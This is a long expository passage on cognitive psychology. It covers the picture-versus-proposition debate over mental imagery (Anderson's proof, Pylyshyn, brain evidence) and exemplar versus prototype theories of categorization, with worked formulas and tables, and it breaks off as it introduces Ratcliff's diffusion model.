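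Opponents of the picture theory thought the mind stores its knowledge of appearances as propositions, the same form it uses for all other knowledge. A proposition is true or false and has a definite structure, but it is more abstract than a sentence, so "The dog chased the cat" and its French translation express the same proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most people, including most experts, probably still accept some form of picture theory.

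### Turning letters and crossing maps

In 1973 the psychologists Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people letters and digits at various tilts and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took roughly half a second to answer when the character was upright and about a second when it was upside down, and their times for other tilts fell in between. Cooper and Shepard inferred that people turn a mental image of the character until it is upright and then compare it with the one in memory. Because the time rises gradually with the tilt, the image seems to pass through the intermediate angles as it turns.

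People take longer to turn a mental image upside down than to rotate it by 45 degrees. Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz argued in 1977 that a list of statements would not naturally produce this pattern. Turning a description upside down should be easier, because one only has to swap "left" with "right" and "above" with "below", while a 45-degree turn produces more complicated relations.

The other main experiment concerned distance. Kosslyn had found in 1973 that people take longer to "see" part of an imagined object when it is further from the part they are focusing on. But the longer distances also had more parts in between. If the mind stores an object as a network of linked statements and attention moves one link at a time, the extra links would explain the delay without any picture.

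In 1978 Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser separated the effects of distance and number of letters by having people scan three different distances across a mental image, passing zero, one or two letters. Scanning time increased linearly with distance, and the number of letters had a separate effect.

In their best-known experiment, people learned to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, such as a hut, a tree and a rock. The experimenters placed the objects so that the 21 distances between pairs all differed by at least half a centimetre. Participants then imagined the map, focused on one named object and heard a second word. If the word named another object on the map, they scanned across the image to it and pressed a button when they reached it. Half the words named nothing on the map, and for these they pressed a different button. People took longer to reach objects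 that were farther away.

A second group did the same task but only had to decide whether the word named something on the map, and did not have to use the image to do so. Distance had no effect on their times. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that people did the task using some other representation, which the image merely accompanied.

The remaining explanation was that people might store nearby objects together in memory and so retrieve them together. To test this, the experimenters showed people simple faces, with the eyes at one of three distances from the mouth. They removed the picture before telling people how large to imagine it, so the imagined size could not have affected how people had stored the face. Scanning from mouth to eyes still took longer on larger images, as well as on longer faces.

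### Anderson's proof

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments could not decide between pictures and propositions. Such an experiment tests a representation only together with the processes that use it, so a theorist can make up for a difference between two representations by changing the processes.

Anderson thought the arguments against pictures were no better. Pylyshyn had objected in 1973 that when people forget part of an image, they lose a meaningful part, such as a lamp, rather than an arbitrary piece, such as a corner. Anderson replied that a set of small pictures joined by verbal labels would also lose whole meaningful parts. Pylyshyn had also argued that people can describe pictures in words only if the mind translates both into a third, more abstract code. But if translating between two codes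 always needs a third, translating from pictures into that third code needs a fourth, and so on without end.

To show how general the problem is, Anderson divided any model into three kinds of process. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation. Transformation, *T*, turns one representation into another. Decoding, *D*, turns a representation into a response. With one transformation, the response is *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))), or *DTE*(*S*) for short, with the processes applied from right to left.

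A rule, *f*, can translate the first kind of representation into a different kind. The rule must be one-to-one, so that no two representations of the first kind have the same translation. It then has an inverse, *f*⁻¹, which translates back, and a machine must be able to compute both. A list that records which letter someone saw but not its tilt would fail the one-to-one requirement, because many different grids would have the same list.

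Given such a rule, we can build a second model from the first:

*E** = *fE* (encode as before, then translate)

*T** = *fTf*⁻¹ (translate back, transform, then translate again)

*D** = *Df*⁻¹ (translate back, then respond)

Running the second model on the same stimulus gives

*D***T***E**(*S*) = *Df*⁻¹ *fTf*⁻¹ *fE*(*S*) = *DTE*(*S*)

Translating something with *f* and then back with *f*⁻¹ changes nothing, so the two models give the same response to every stimulus. This cancellation also happens between successive transformations, so the result holds for any number of them. At each stage, the second model's representation is the translation of the first model's.

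The two models go through the same stages but need not take the same time, because *T** has three operations where *T* has one. Anderson therefore assumed that the second model can work faster. If *T* takes 30 milliseconds, then translating back, transforming and translating again must take 30 milliseconds altogether. The response times then match too and, as with serial and parallel search, collecting more of them will not help distinguish the models. Anderson accepted that better knowledge of the brain might rule out such speeds, but he thought that nobody yet had it.

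The translations can also be unnecessary in practice. The proof shows that at least one suitable *T** exists, but a much simpler process may do the same job.

### The letter R as a grid and as a list

Anderson illustrated this with Cooper and Shepard's task. In his picture model, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros showing which squares are filled. Encoding copies the display into the grid, and each transformation turns the grid slightly about its centre. When the letter is upright, the model compares it with a stored R and answers "normal" if enough squares match. (The model has to know when a letter is upright before recognising it, and Anderson assumed that some feature gives this away.)

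The propositional model represents the R as a list of statements that specify the shape and length of each of its six lines, where the line ends and the angles it makes with its neighbours. These statements stay the same when the letter turns, but five others change because they give the direction of the letter's main points from the place where the middle bar joins the stem.

The table shows these five directions for an R that starts 20 degrees anticlockwise from upright and turns back in steps of 10 degrees. Directions run anticlockwise from 0, which is directly to the right. The upright values are Anderson's and the others follow from them.

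| Point on the letter | Start | After one step | After two steps (upright) | Upright mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the stem | 110° | 100° | 90° | 90° |
| Outer end of the top bar | 83° | 73° | 63° | 117° |
| Outer end of the middle bar | 20° | 10° | 0° | 180° |
| Foot of the stem | 290° | 280° | 270° | 270° |
| Foot of the leg | 335° | 325° | 315° | 225° |

All five directions change by the same amount, so the model is in effect adjusting a single number, the letter's orientation. Once the orientation is upright, comparing the list with a stored one shows whether the letter is normal or a mirror image. An upside-down letter needs 18 steps in either model. If each step takes 30 milliseconds, rotation takes 540 milliseconds in both, close to the extra half-second that people take.

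The propositional model can subtract 10 from each direction without converting its list into a grid and back, so it needs no special speed. But it could also subtract 180 at once, which leaves unexplained why it should go in small steps. Anderson replied to Kosslyn and Pomerantz that the same question arises for the picture model, because a computer can work out where each point of a grid will be after a half turn as easily as after a turn of one degree. Gradual rotation is an auxiliary assumption in both models, and he saw no reason to call it more arbitrary in one than in the other.

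If the models correspond so closely, they may not be different theories. Anderson reported that some people felt the distinction became almost meaningless, and he agreed. The models would count as the same procedure under Buller's test, which requires only that their states and transitions correspond, but not under Pylyshyn's stricter standard, because turning a grid and subtracting from a number are different basic operations. So the proof leaves a real question unanswered only if there is a fact about which basic operations the mind has. Pylyshyn thought there was, and most of the later dispute rests on that assumption.

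### What the critics attacked

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies and argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. One supposed fallacy concerns the translation rule between rival theories. Hayes-Roth denied that an invertible function connects their corresponding states.

The picture and description theories that psychologists actually hold often preserve different information. A coarse grid may blur two small marks into one, while a list keeps them separate. A list may record that a lamp was beside a chair without recording the distance between them, which a picture would almost certainly show. In such cases there is no one-to-one translation between the two representations, so an experiment could distinguish the theories. But Anderson had stated that his proof requires such a translation, and he constructs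 the rival theory to provide one. A defender of propositions can add statements to the list until it preserves everything in the picture. Hayes-Roth's objection therefore shows that behaviour can distinguish particular theories, but not that it can rule out propositions in general.

Hayes-Roth had a stronger argument in denying that a propositional model deserves equal credibility just because it can account for data that support an image model. Someone who waits for the results and then translates the successful theory has not predicted anything. Kosslyn and colleagues similarly objected that, although Anderson's approach could explain the rotation findings, picture theories had predicted them and had led to new experiments. Anderson replied that a successful prediction supports a representation and its processes together. This seems fair for rotation, since a grid does not require rotation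 to proceed in small steps. It is less convincing for the island map, where a spatial display and a scan at steady speed lead directly to an effect of distance.

Experiments can also refute a particular propositional model, even if they cannot refute them all. Kosslyn had found that people take longer to see the parts of an animal when they imagine it small. On one propositional account, people asked for a small image recall fewer facts about the animal, so they are less likely to have the relevant one ready. They should recall the facts most strongly associated with the animal first. Kosslyn tested this with pairs such as a cat's claws and its head. The claws are smaller but more strongly associated with cats. People who only had to say whether cats have these parts were faster for the claws, whereas people who looked for them on a mental image were faster for the head. This counts against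 a list ordered by association. A propositional theorist could still propose a second list, ordered by size and used only for imagery, but each such repair makes the theory less attractive.

Although Pylyshyn favoured descriptions himself, in 1979 he objected to a different premise, that responses and their times are all the evidence there is. His preference for theories that explain their timing, described in the first section, counts against Anderson's general construction, in which the theorist sets the speed of the translations to whatever the other model requires. The two models of the letter R are not affected, because in both the time depends on the number of steps.

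Pylyshyn also argued more generally that a claim can be definite before anyone knows how to test it. The question is therefore still meaningful despite Anderson's proof, but the proof increases the need for evidence beyond people's responses and response times.

### What Anderson allowed

Anderson himself named parsimony, efficiency and physiology as possible sources of such evidence. He thought the first two might show whether people have one kind of code or several, but not whether any of the codes was a picture.

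A theory with a single abstract code is more parsimonious, because one set of laws can cover everything people remember. It would be harder to defend if memory for visual material followed different laws from memory for words, and there was some evidence that it did. In one study, people who had memorised faces as wholes recognised complex ones as quickly as simple ones, but people who had memorised them as verbal descriptions did not. Cooper and Peter Podgorny similarly found that people recognised polygons with 24 corners as quickly as those with six. Anderson was not sure that people were checking the whole shape, because the wrong alternatives for complex polygons had more corners out of place, so people could have caught them by checking a smaller proportion of the shape. His own experiments had found that words and pictures interfere with each other in memory, which fits a common code.

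How efficient a format is depends on the processes available to use it. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had suggested that a map is better than a table of distances for telling whether three cities lie in a straight line, but Anderson pointed out that the table can do this too. If the distances are 120, 80 and 200 miles, the cities are in line, because the first two add up to the third. Still, he noticed that programmers had added arrays and strings of text to the computer language LISP, which originally had only lists, because some kinds of work were too slow without them. He found this a compelling reason to expect the mind to have separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information.

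Anderson granted that if researchers found a grid of activity on the brain's surface in the shape of the imagined object, it would be unreasonable to explain it away, but he thought such a discovery unlikely. The physiological evidence at the time was mostly that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. This is weak evidence about the format of mental images, because the right half could be storing propositions about how things look.

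Anderson still thought imagery research was useful. Even when several models predict the same behaviour, an experiment can show that all of them are wrong. If people responded equally fast at every tilt, for example, both models of the letter R would fail. He said no existing model accounted for all the findings on imagery, and he thought building one that did was more worthwhile than deciding between pictures and propositions. He later developed rational analysis, which tries to predict behaviour from the demands of a task with few assumptions about mechanism.

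### Does the effect depend on what people believe?

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, describes a way to learn more from behaviour by separating two kinds of effect. Some effects come from the mind's architecture, which does not change when a person learns something new or adopts a different goal. Others come from what people know about the things they are thinking of. Pylyshyn illustrates the difference with a box that emits short and long pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after the sequence long, short, long, short. An engineer could search the wiring and never find the cause of this pattern, because the pulses are Morse code for English words. Two shorts are I, one short is E, and long, short, long, short is C, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The same wiring would produce a different pattern if the words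 were in another language.

Something similar may happen in imagery. When people imagine looking at a white wall through a yellow filter and then sliding a blue filter over it, those who know about filters see green, and those who don't often see the wrong colour. Their images show what they believe would happen. Similarly, if someone asked to imagine a performance of the Minute Waltz finishes in ten seconds, we learn only that they have not done what they were asked.

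Pylyshyn therefore proposed a test called cognitive penetrability. An effect is cognitively penetrable if changing what people believe, or what they think the task is, changes it in a way that makes sense given the new belief. The architecture alone cannot produce such an effect. But an effect that resists new instructions may still come from knowledge, since some beliefs survive being contradicted.

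He applied the test to map scanning. On his account, people told to imagine looking from the hut to the rock take this as a request to simulate really looking. They know it takes longer to look across a longer distance, so they wait longer before pressing the button. This knowledge is tacit, meaning they may be unable to put it into words. They need not be trying to please the experimenter or have any theory of how vision works.

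In one experiment, Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a map with a light at each location, where each light went off as the next went on. People then imagined this map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map, heard the name of a second and reported the direction from the second place back to the first. They had to consult both places, but distance again had no effect on response times.

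These results show that using an imagined map does not always involve crossing the space between two points. Critics of the lights experiment called this obvious, and Pylyshyn more or less agrees in *Seeing and Visualizing*. Kosslyn's second group had also shown no effect of distance when they did not have to scan. It doesn't follow that when people do scan, their times come from tacit knowledge. A paper map has distances whether someone slides a finger across it or lifts the finger and puts it down elsewhere. Kosslyn's 1979 model included an operation for jumping across an image, and he maintained that people who do scan can change their speed but cannot remove the effect of distance.

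Pylyshyn replies that the explanation then comes entirely from the process. People can imagine scanning quickly, slowly or with a pause in the middle, and if a spatial image is compatible with all of these, it is hard to say what the image contributes. This is much the same as Anderson's point that experiments test a representation and a process together, but directed against pictures. The objection would be stronger if people could scan just as easily in ways that no display allows, such as taking less time to cover a longer distance at the same speed.

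In 1981 Pylyshyn argued that mental rotation is penetrable too, because instructions and the exact form of the task can alter its effects.

The tacit-knowledge account also has a weakness: it can explain almost anything. Farah (1987), in *Is visual imagery really visual?*, points out that whenever imagining resembles seeing, however subtly, someone can say that people tacitly knew about the resemblance. Testing the account would require an independent way to find out what people know. When researchers asked people to predict the results of scanning experiments, their predictions were often wrong. Pylyshyn answers that this tests people's opinions about psychology, not their memory of what seeing is like. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves few ways to show that the account is wrong.

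Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker came closer to finding one. They asked people to judge whether an arrow pointed at a remembered dot. People took longer for more distant dots, as the participants predicted, but they were also unexpectedly slow for the nearest ones. Pylyshyn suggests that a separate mechanism, perhaps crowding of attention, caused the exception. More recently, Borst and Kosslyn compared scanning in imagery with scanning during perception and found that people who were faster at one tended to be faster at the other. To explain this by tacit knowledge, we would have to assume that people know how their own scanning speed compares with other people's, or can at least reproduce it accurately.

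Nancy Kerr asked people who had been blind from birth to imagine a household object, such as a radio, next to either a car or a paperclip, and then to find a part of it, such as the dial. Like sighted people, they took longer to find the dial when the radio was next to the car and so had to be imagined as small. They could not have been simulating what it is like to see a small object. They may have been using knowledge gained by touch, or a representation that is spatial but not visual. Such a spatial representation could be an array, since an array does not have to contain light and colour.

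Another worry was that experimenters' expectations might have influenced the results of imagery experiments. When Margaret Intons-Peterson led her research assistants to expect different results, the results shifted accordingly. Farah notes that these expectations affected only the overall level of performance and did not produce the detailed patterns that imagery researchers had reported.

### What the brain evidence adds

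Farah hoped to resolve the stalemate with evidence from the brain. Studies of blood flow and electrical activity had found that visual areas become active when people imagine things. Some patients who lost their sight through damage to the visual cortex also seemed to lose their imagery, although many of their other abilities survived. Tacit knowledge does not easily explain these findings, because people may know how long it takes to look across a map but probably don't know how to increase blood flow to their visual cortex.

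This is good evidence that imagery and vision share some mechanisms, but Farah cautioned that it does not settle whether images are stored as pictures or descriptions. Vision itself might produce descriptions, and imagery could then use the same ones.

The case for pictures also depends on the early visual areas being laid out like maps, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Kosslyn (1994) reported activity in the medial occipital cortex, where the earliest of these areas are, while people formed images. The activity was in different places for large and small images, as expected if larger images spread further across the map. This was the closest anyone had come to finding the grid that Anderson thought unlikely.

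Pylyshyn argued that even if all these findings were correct, they would not show that people think by inspecting a display in the cortex. A mapped area could be active during imagery without any later process using the distances on the map. He also argued that imagery does not depend on the ability to see. Some patients who can no longer recognise objects in front of them can still imagine them vividly. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which both abilities use the same display.

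Later imaging has made the role of the early visual areas less certain. Spagna, Hajhajate and colleagues (2021) combined the results of many studies in *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus, but not the early visual cortex*. The fusiform gyrus processes objects, faces and words more than exact positions. If imagery depends mainly on areas like this one, the argument from cortical maps is much weaker. But studies that average activity over a whole region can miss fine patterns within it, so the early areas may still contribute.

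Researchers have also begun to study people who say that they cannot form mental images at all, a condition that Adam Zeman and colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) found that people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate at mental rotation, and linked this to differences in cognitive strategies. If turning a letter or a shape required a picture before the mind's eye, they should have found it very difficult. So good performance on a rotation task does not show that someone experienced an image. The result also suggests that different people do the task in different ways, as Fific's participants did when searching memory.

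In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used activity in the early visual cortex to work out what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, even though these people reported seeing nothing. Whether someone experiences an image is therefore a poor guide to what their visual cortex is doing, and the absence of that experience does not prove that they rely on descriptions rather than pictures.

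A computer can decode a pattern that the rest of the brain ignores, so decoding alone cannot show that the brain uses the pattern. Altering activity at particular points on the cortical map while someone scans an image would be more informative. If mental images are stored as pictures, this should disturb the matching parts of the image, and moving two points of activity further apart should increase the time it takes to scan between the matching parts.

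## Are categories stored as examples or as averages?

The dispute over mental images was about the form in which the mind stores what someone has seen, while the dispute over categories is about how much of it the mind stores. People who have met a few dozen dogs can usually recognise a new animal as a dog, even if the breed is new to them. According to exemplar theory, they remember the individual dogs, or exemplars, and compare the new animal with all of them. According to prototype theory, they have formed an average dog, the prototype, and compare the new animal with that.

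The mathematical versions of the two theories differ in only one place. Psychologists have fitted them to people's answers for decades without agreeing on which theory is right.

### Two formulas

Both models assume that the similarity between two items falls off exponentially with the distance between them:

similarity = exp(−*c* × distance)

The sensitivity, *c*, sets how quickly similarity falls. Identical items have a similarity of 1. The exemplar model adds up the test item's similarity to every stored example of a category, whereas the prototype model takes its similarity to the category's average. If *S*_A and *S*_B are the results for categories A and B, both models give the same rule for the answer:

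probability of answering A = *S*_A / (*S*_A + *S*_B)

Suppose someone learns that lines of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres belong to category A and lines of 7, 8 and 9 centimetres to category B. The averages are 2 and 8. With *c* = 0.5, the models give these results:

| Test line | Exemplar *S*_A | Exemplar *S*_B | Exemplar probability of A | Prototype *S*_A | Prototype *S*_B | Prototype probability of A |
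|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 1.198 | 0.441 | 0.73 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.73 |
| 3 cm | 1.974 | 0.267 | 0.88 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.88 |
| 2 cm | 2.213 | 0.162 | 0.93 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0.95 |
| 1 cm | 1.974 | 0.098 | 0.95 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.95 |

The agreement at 4 centimetres is exact. The 2-centimetre line is at the average of category A, so its similarity to the test line is the same as the average's. The 3-centimetre line is one centimetre nearer to the test line, so its similarity is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as great. The 1-centimetre line is one centimetre further away, so its similarity is 0.61 times as great. Together the three examples have 1 + 1.65 + 0.61 = 3.26 times the similarity of the average. The lines in category B are spaced in the same way, so *S*_B is also 3.26 times as large as in the prototype model, and the factor cancels.

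The same reasoning applies to every test line from 3 to 7 centimetres and every line at or beyond the outer ends of the categories. The models' predictions differ only when a category has examples on both sides of the test line, as category A does at 2 centimetres.

No number of answers about lines midway between the categories could separate these two models, though an experimenter might naturally test there because people are least certain about those lines. Even at 2 centimetres, it would take about 500 answers for the gap between 0.93 and 0.95 to reach twice the standard error.

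Spreading out one category can make the two models' predictions differ, but a response bias (a general preference for one category) can remove the difference. If the lines in category B were 5, 8 and 11 centimetres, their average would still be 8, so the prototype model's probability of A for the 4-centimetre line would stay at 0.73, while the exemplar model's would drop to 0.61. Researchers often allow for a response bias, and a prototype model with the right bias towards B would also give 0.61. Items with several features are a better test, because two such items can be equally far from the prototype and still have different numbers of close neighbours.

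### The 5-4 structure

Medin and Schaffer (1978) designed categories of this kind in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. Their items were geometric forms that differed in colour, shape, size and number. Each feature had two possible values, so four binary digits can describe any item. People learned five items in category A (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111) and four in category B (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000). This "5-4" structure became a standard test of the two theories.

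The usual prototypes are 1111 for A and 0000 for B. No single feature determines an item's category, but someone who ignored the second feature and went by the majority of the other three would sort all nine items correctly.

The important comparison is between 1110 and 1010, which later researchers labelled A1 and A2. They differ only in their second feature, where A1 has the value typical of category A. A prototype model must therefore predict that A1 is at least as easy to classify as A2, however much attention people pay to each feature. But A1 differs by one feature from one other item in A and two in B, while A2 differs by one feature from two other items in A and none in B. If people compare items with remembered examples, they should misclassify A1 more often than A2.

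In Medin and Schaffer's model, each mismatching feature multiplies similarity by a number between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to the exponential formula, because adding distances multiplies similarities. The table sets this number to 0.3 for every feature.

| Item | Exemplar probability of A | Prototype probability of A | Average errors during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1110) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 4.9 |
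| A2 (1010) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| 1111 (not shown during learning) | 0.86 | 0.99 | – |

The 32 participants made more errors on A1, as the exemplar model predicts. In a later test they again did better on A2, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

The last row shows why some older evidence for prototypes was weak. Psychologists had found that people classify a prototype they have never seen about as well as items they have practised, and inferred that people store an average. The exemplar model gives the unseen 1111 a higher probability than A1 or A2 without storing any average, because 1111 is close to four of the five examples in A. People also forget practised items faster than prototypes, which looked like further evidence for a separate, longer-lasting average. Medin and Schaffer explained this too, by assuming that remembered examples become harder to tell apart over time.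 This affects practised items more, because classifying them depends on retrieving their own memory traces.

### Thirty results, analysed three times

In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model*, Smith and Minda (2000) reanalysed 30 uses of the 5-4 structure from eight articles. They argued that such small, poorly organised and hard-to-learn categories encourage people to memorise the items, so the results might not apply to other categories. In their analysis, exemplar models fitted better only because they reproduced people's advantage on practised items, and other models fitted equally well once they could do the same. They also reported that an important qualitative prediction of exemplar theory did not hold overall.

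The exemplar theorist Robert Nosofsky replied in *Exemplar representation without generalization?* (2000) that many of the 30 data sets came from experiments that could not distinguish the models. In some of these experiments, people had not really learned the 5-4 structure. Nosofsky also objected that the memory Smith and Minda had added to the prototype model was all-or-none, whereas in exemplar theory remembered examples also help people classify items that resemble them.

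In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms widened the set of candidates to include models in which people divide a category into groups and store an average for each group. There are 52 ways to divide a category of five items and 15 ways to divide one of four, giving 52 × 15 = 780 models. The prototype model, with one group per category, is at one extreme, and the exemplar model, with every item in its own group, at the other. All 780 have five adjustable parameters, so none can fit better just by having more parameters.

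The exemplar model was the best of the 780 models for only two of the 30 data sets, and the prototype model was best for none. Different intermediate models were best for the others, but the exemplar model had the best average rank, 82.6, compared with 251.7 for the prototype model. Its average rank improved to 29.4 when Vanpaemel and colleagues left out the doubtful designs. The exemplar model even came first when experimenters had told people to use a prototype or a rule. When people had to answer quickly, the prototype model came second and the exemplar model 81st.

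The exemplar model thus describes the 5-4 results fairly well judging by its average rank, but it was seldom the best description of any one experiment. Comparing only the two extremes would not have revealed this.

In *Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998), people learned to sort six-letter nonsense words into two categories of seven words each. These categories were larger and easier to tell apart than the ones psychologists usually studied. The prototype model fitted better early in learning, but its advantage slowly faded. With smaller, less distinct categories, the exemplar model fitted better from the start. Smith and Minda fitted the models to each person's data separately because earlier work had found that averaging across people put the prototype model at a disadvantage.

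Smith and Minda suggested that people begin with prototypes and later rely more on memorised examples. If so, an experiment that analyses only the end of a long training session will tend to favour exemplars. But exemplar theorists have reinterpreted many such findings. In *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen argued that a single exemplar model could explain a wide range of results that others had attributed to prototypes or rules. More recently, Donald Homa and colleagues trained people on dot patterns that never repeated, which seems to leave little opportunity to memorise examples. They thought the results severely challenged exemplar theory, but Hu and Nosofsky (2022) offered an exemplar-based account of this case too.

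### When the average is taken

In 1990 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that behaviour cannot show whether people store examples or averages if defenders of each theory are free to choose how people retrieve what they have stored. Anderson's proof about mental images involves the same trade-off between representation and process.

In the example with lines, someone might store the lengths 1, 2 and 3 separately but average them whenever a test line appears. This person would have only examples in memory but would answer exactly as the prototype model predicts. Hintzman's MINERVA 2 is a working model of this general kind. It stores a separate trace of every encounter, even repeated encounters with the same individual, but can produce something like a prototype when it retrieves many traces together.

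It is harder to reproduce the behaviour of stored examples from a stored average. An average of 2 centimetres could come from lines of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres or from lines of 0.5, 2 and 3.5, and the exemplar model gives different answers for the two sets. But a richer summary could record that the lines average 2 centimetres and are spaced one centimetre apart, which is enough to calculate the exemplar model's answers. Barsalou's argument therefore applies to theories of abstraction in general. The simple prototype model, which keeps only the average, can still fail, as it did with A1 and A2.

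In *Categorization as probability density estimation*, Ashby and Alfonso-Reese (1995) treated both models as ways to estimate a probability density, a curve that shows how often each kind of item occurs in a category. Someone who knows the curves for categories A and B can classify a 4-centimetre line by comparing the heights of the two curves at 4 centimetres.

A prototype model corresponds to parametric estimation in statistics. It assumes the curve has a certain shape, such as a single peak, and uses the examples only to estimate details such as the peak's location. An exemplar model corresponds to nonparametric estimation. It puts a small bump at each example and adds up the bumps, so the curve can take almost any shape.

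If a category has the shape that a prototype model assumes, good prototype and exemplar estimates both approach the true curve as examples accumulate, and people using either method will come to give the same answers. A long training session can therefore make the theories harder to distinguish. Categories that violate the assumption are more informative. Suppose category A contains lines of 1 and 9 centimetres and category B contains only lines of 5. Both averages are 5, so a prototype model can do no better than guess, while an exemplar model with enough sensitivity can tell the categories apart. If people learn these categories, they cannot be using one average for each, but they could still be using two averages for A, as in the intermediate models that Vanpaemel and colleagues tested.

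### Looking for the models in the brain

Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, tried to use brain scans to decide between the two models. Twenty people learned the 5-4 categories and were then scanned while they classified the nine practised items and the seven remaining combinations of features, without feedback. Both models accounted well for their answers, and only one participant's answers fitted one model clearly better than the other.

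Mack and colleagues then compared the models on representational match, which is an item's total similarity to everything stored, *S*_A + *S*_B. The probability of answering A depends only on the ratio of *S*_A to *S*_B, so two models can give the same answer with different totals. With the similarities used for the 5-4 table, A is the more likely answer in both models for A1 and for the unseen prototype 1111. Moving from A1 to 1111 lowers the match from 2.21 to 1.51 in the exemplar model, which has no stored copy of 1111, but raises it from 0.33 to 1.01 in the prototype model.

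The researchers trained a program to predict each item's match from the pattern of activity across the whole brain. They measured its success by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They also ran a model recovery test to see whether their analysis could identify which model had been used to simulate data. They simulated activity at 5,000 points in the brain, with one model's match values in 5 percent of them and noise in the rest. The analysis identified the right model each time. For example, the exemplar model scored 3.06 on data containing its own values and 0.01 on data containing the prototype model's.

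In the real scans, brain activity was more consistent with the exemplar model for 13 people and with the prototype model for one. The other six showed no clear difference. Averaged across people, the correlation between predicted and actual match was 0.67 for the exemplar model and 0.46 for the prototype model, so the prototype model also had some predictive success.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that a quantity calculated inside the correct model should also be visible in brain activity. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, acknowledges that choosing between models in this way means preferring continuity between the levels of explanation. The assumption is reasonable, but a brain could compare an item with stored examples without producing any signal proportional to the total similarity. Even if it does produce one, the brain may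 not use it, as with decoded mental images.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. A practised item matches its own stored example perfectly, which adds 1 to its match in the exemplar model. With the values in the 5-4 table, all nine practised items have a higher exemplar match than any of the seven new ones. A brain signal that only distinguished familiar from unfamiliar items would therefore favour the exemplar model, for the same reason that Smith and Minda gave for its success with behaviour. The model recovery test doesn't address this, because the simulated brains contained only exemplar or prototype signals. Mack and colleagues also found that, in several brain areas, items that were similar under the exemplar model, with its fitted attention to each feature, produced similar patterns of activity. Familiarity alone would not easily explain that.

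### Signs of both

*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) describes a task designed to encourage both kinds of memory. People in a scanner learned two species of cartoon animal, Febbles and Badoons, which varied in eight features, such as tail shape and colour. Each species had four training examples, each differing from the species' prototype in two features. In each of four rounds, people studied the labelled examples and took a test. They took a longer test at the end. The analysis included 29 people.

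During the four rounds, people were right about 83 percent of the time on practised animals and 77 percent on new animals equally far from the prototype. The prototype model does not predict this difference, but it fitted the answers better overall. In the first half of learning, the two models fitted about equally well for 66 percent of people. By the final test, the prototype model fitted better for 66 percent.

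Bowman and colleagues used the same measure of match as Mack's group, but looked for brain activity that followed it in six areas chosen in advance. During learning, activity followed the prototype model's match in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobes) and the front part of the hippocampus (a structure important for memory). It followed the exemplar model's match in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex, on the outer surface of the brain. Only the prototype signals remained in the final test.

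The researchers concluded that people can form both kinds of representation for the same categories. The evidence for exemplars is stronger, because the exemplar signal was reliably greater than the prototype signal in the two exemplar areas during learning. In the two prototype areas, the difference between the signals was not reliable until the final test, and then only in the hippocampus. Bowman and colleagues also mention that retrieving several examples together may produce a prototype, which the brain then stores as a new memory. In that case, the two theories would describe successive stages of one process.

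Later studies have not consistently found the two signals in the same places. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations in a perceptual single-category task* (2022) also reports both kinds of signal, but activity in the hippocampus fit the exemplar model and showed no prototype signal. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026), a study of autistic adolescents, found prototype signals in the lateral occipital and inferior parietal cortex, areas that Mack's group had linked to exemplars. Its only exemplar signal was in the cuneus, a visual area at the back of the brain. The participants and tasks differed, so these results do not refute the earlier ones, but a signal's location alone does not reliably show which kind of representation someone is using.

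Brain activity also changes with the question people are answering. In *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required by the task* (2025), researchers recorded electrical brain activity while people classified pictures. When people had to separate birds from other animals, a computer could distinguish the two from the recordings within about 140 milliseconds. When both counted as animals, it could barely distinguish them. Participants presumably knew as much about birds in both tasks, so recordings made during a decision may reflect what the decision requires as well as what people have stored. An experiment that requires only category labels may therefore miss memories of individual examples.

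## Rival models of quick decisions

Models of quick decisions predict both which answer people will give and how long they will take, whereas the exemplar and prototype formulas predict only the answer. In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of dots, most of them moving at random, and presses a button to say whether the rest are drifting left or right. A response usually takes between half a second and a second. A model has to match the proportion of errors and the whole spread of response times, separately for correct answers and errors, which is harder than matching averages. Two widely used models both do this well, but they give different explanations for why the same person answers quickly on one trial and slowly, or wrongly, on the next.

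### Noisy evidence and two boundaries

Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion model in 1978. It assumes that people take in evidence a little at a time and that each sample is unreliable. A running total starts at a point *z*, somewhere between a lower boundary at 0 (say, "left") and an upper boundary at *a* ("right"). In each small slice of time, *dt*, the total changes by

*dx* = *v dt* + *s dW*

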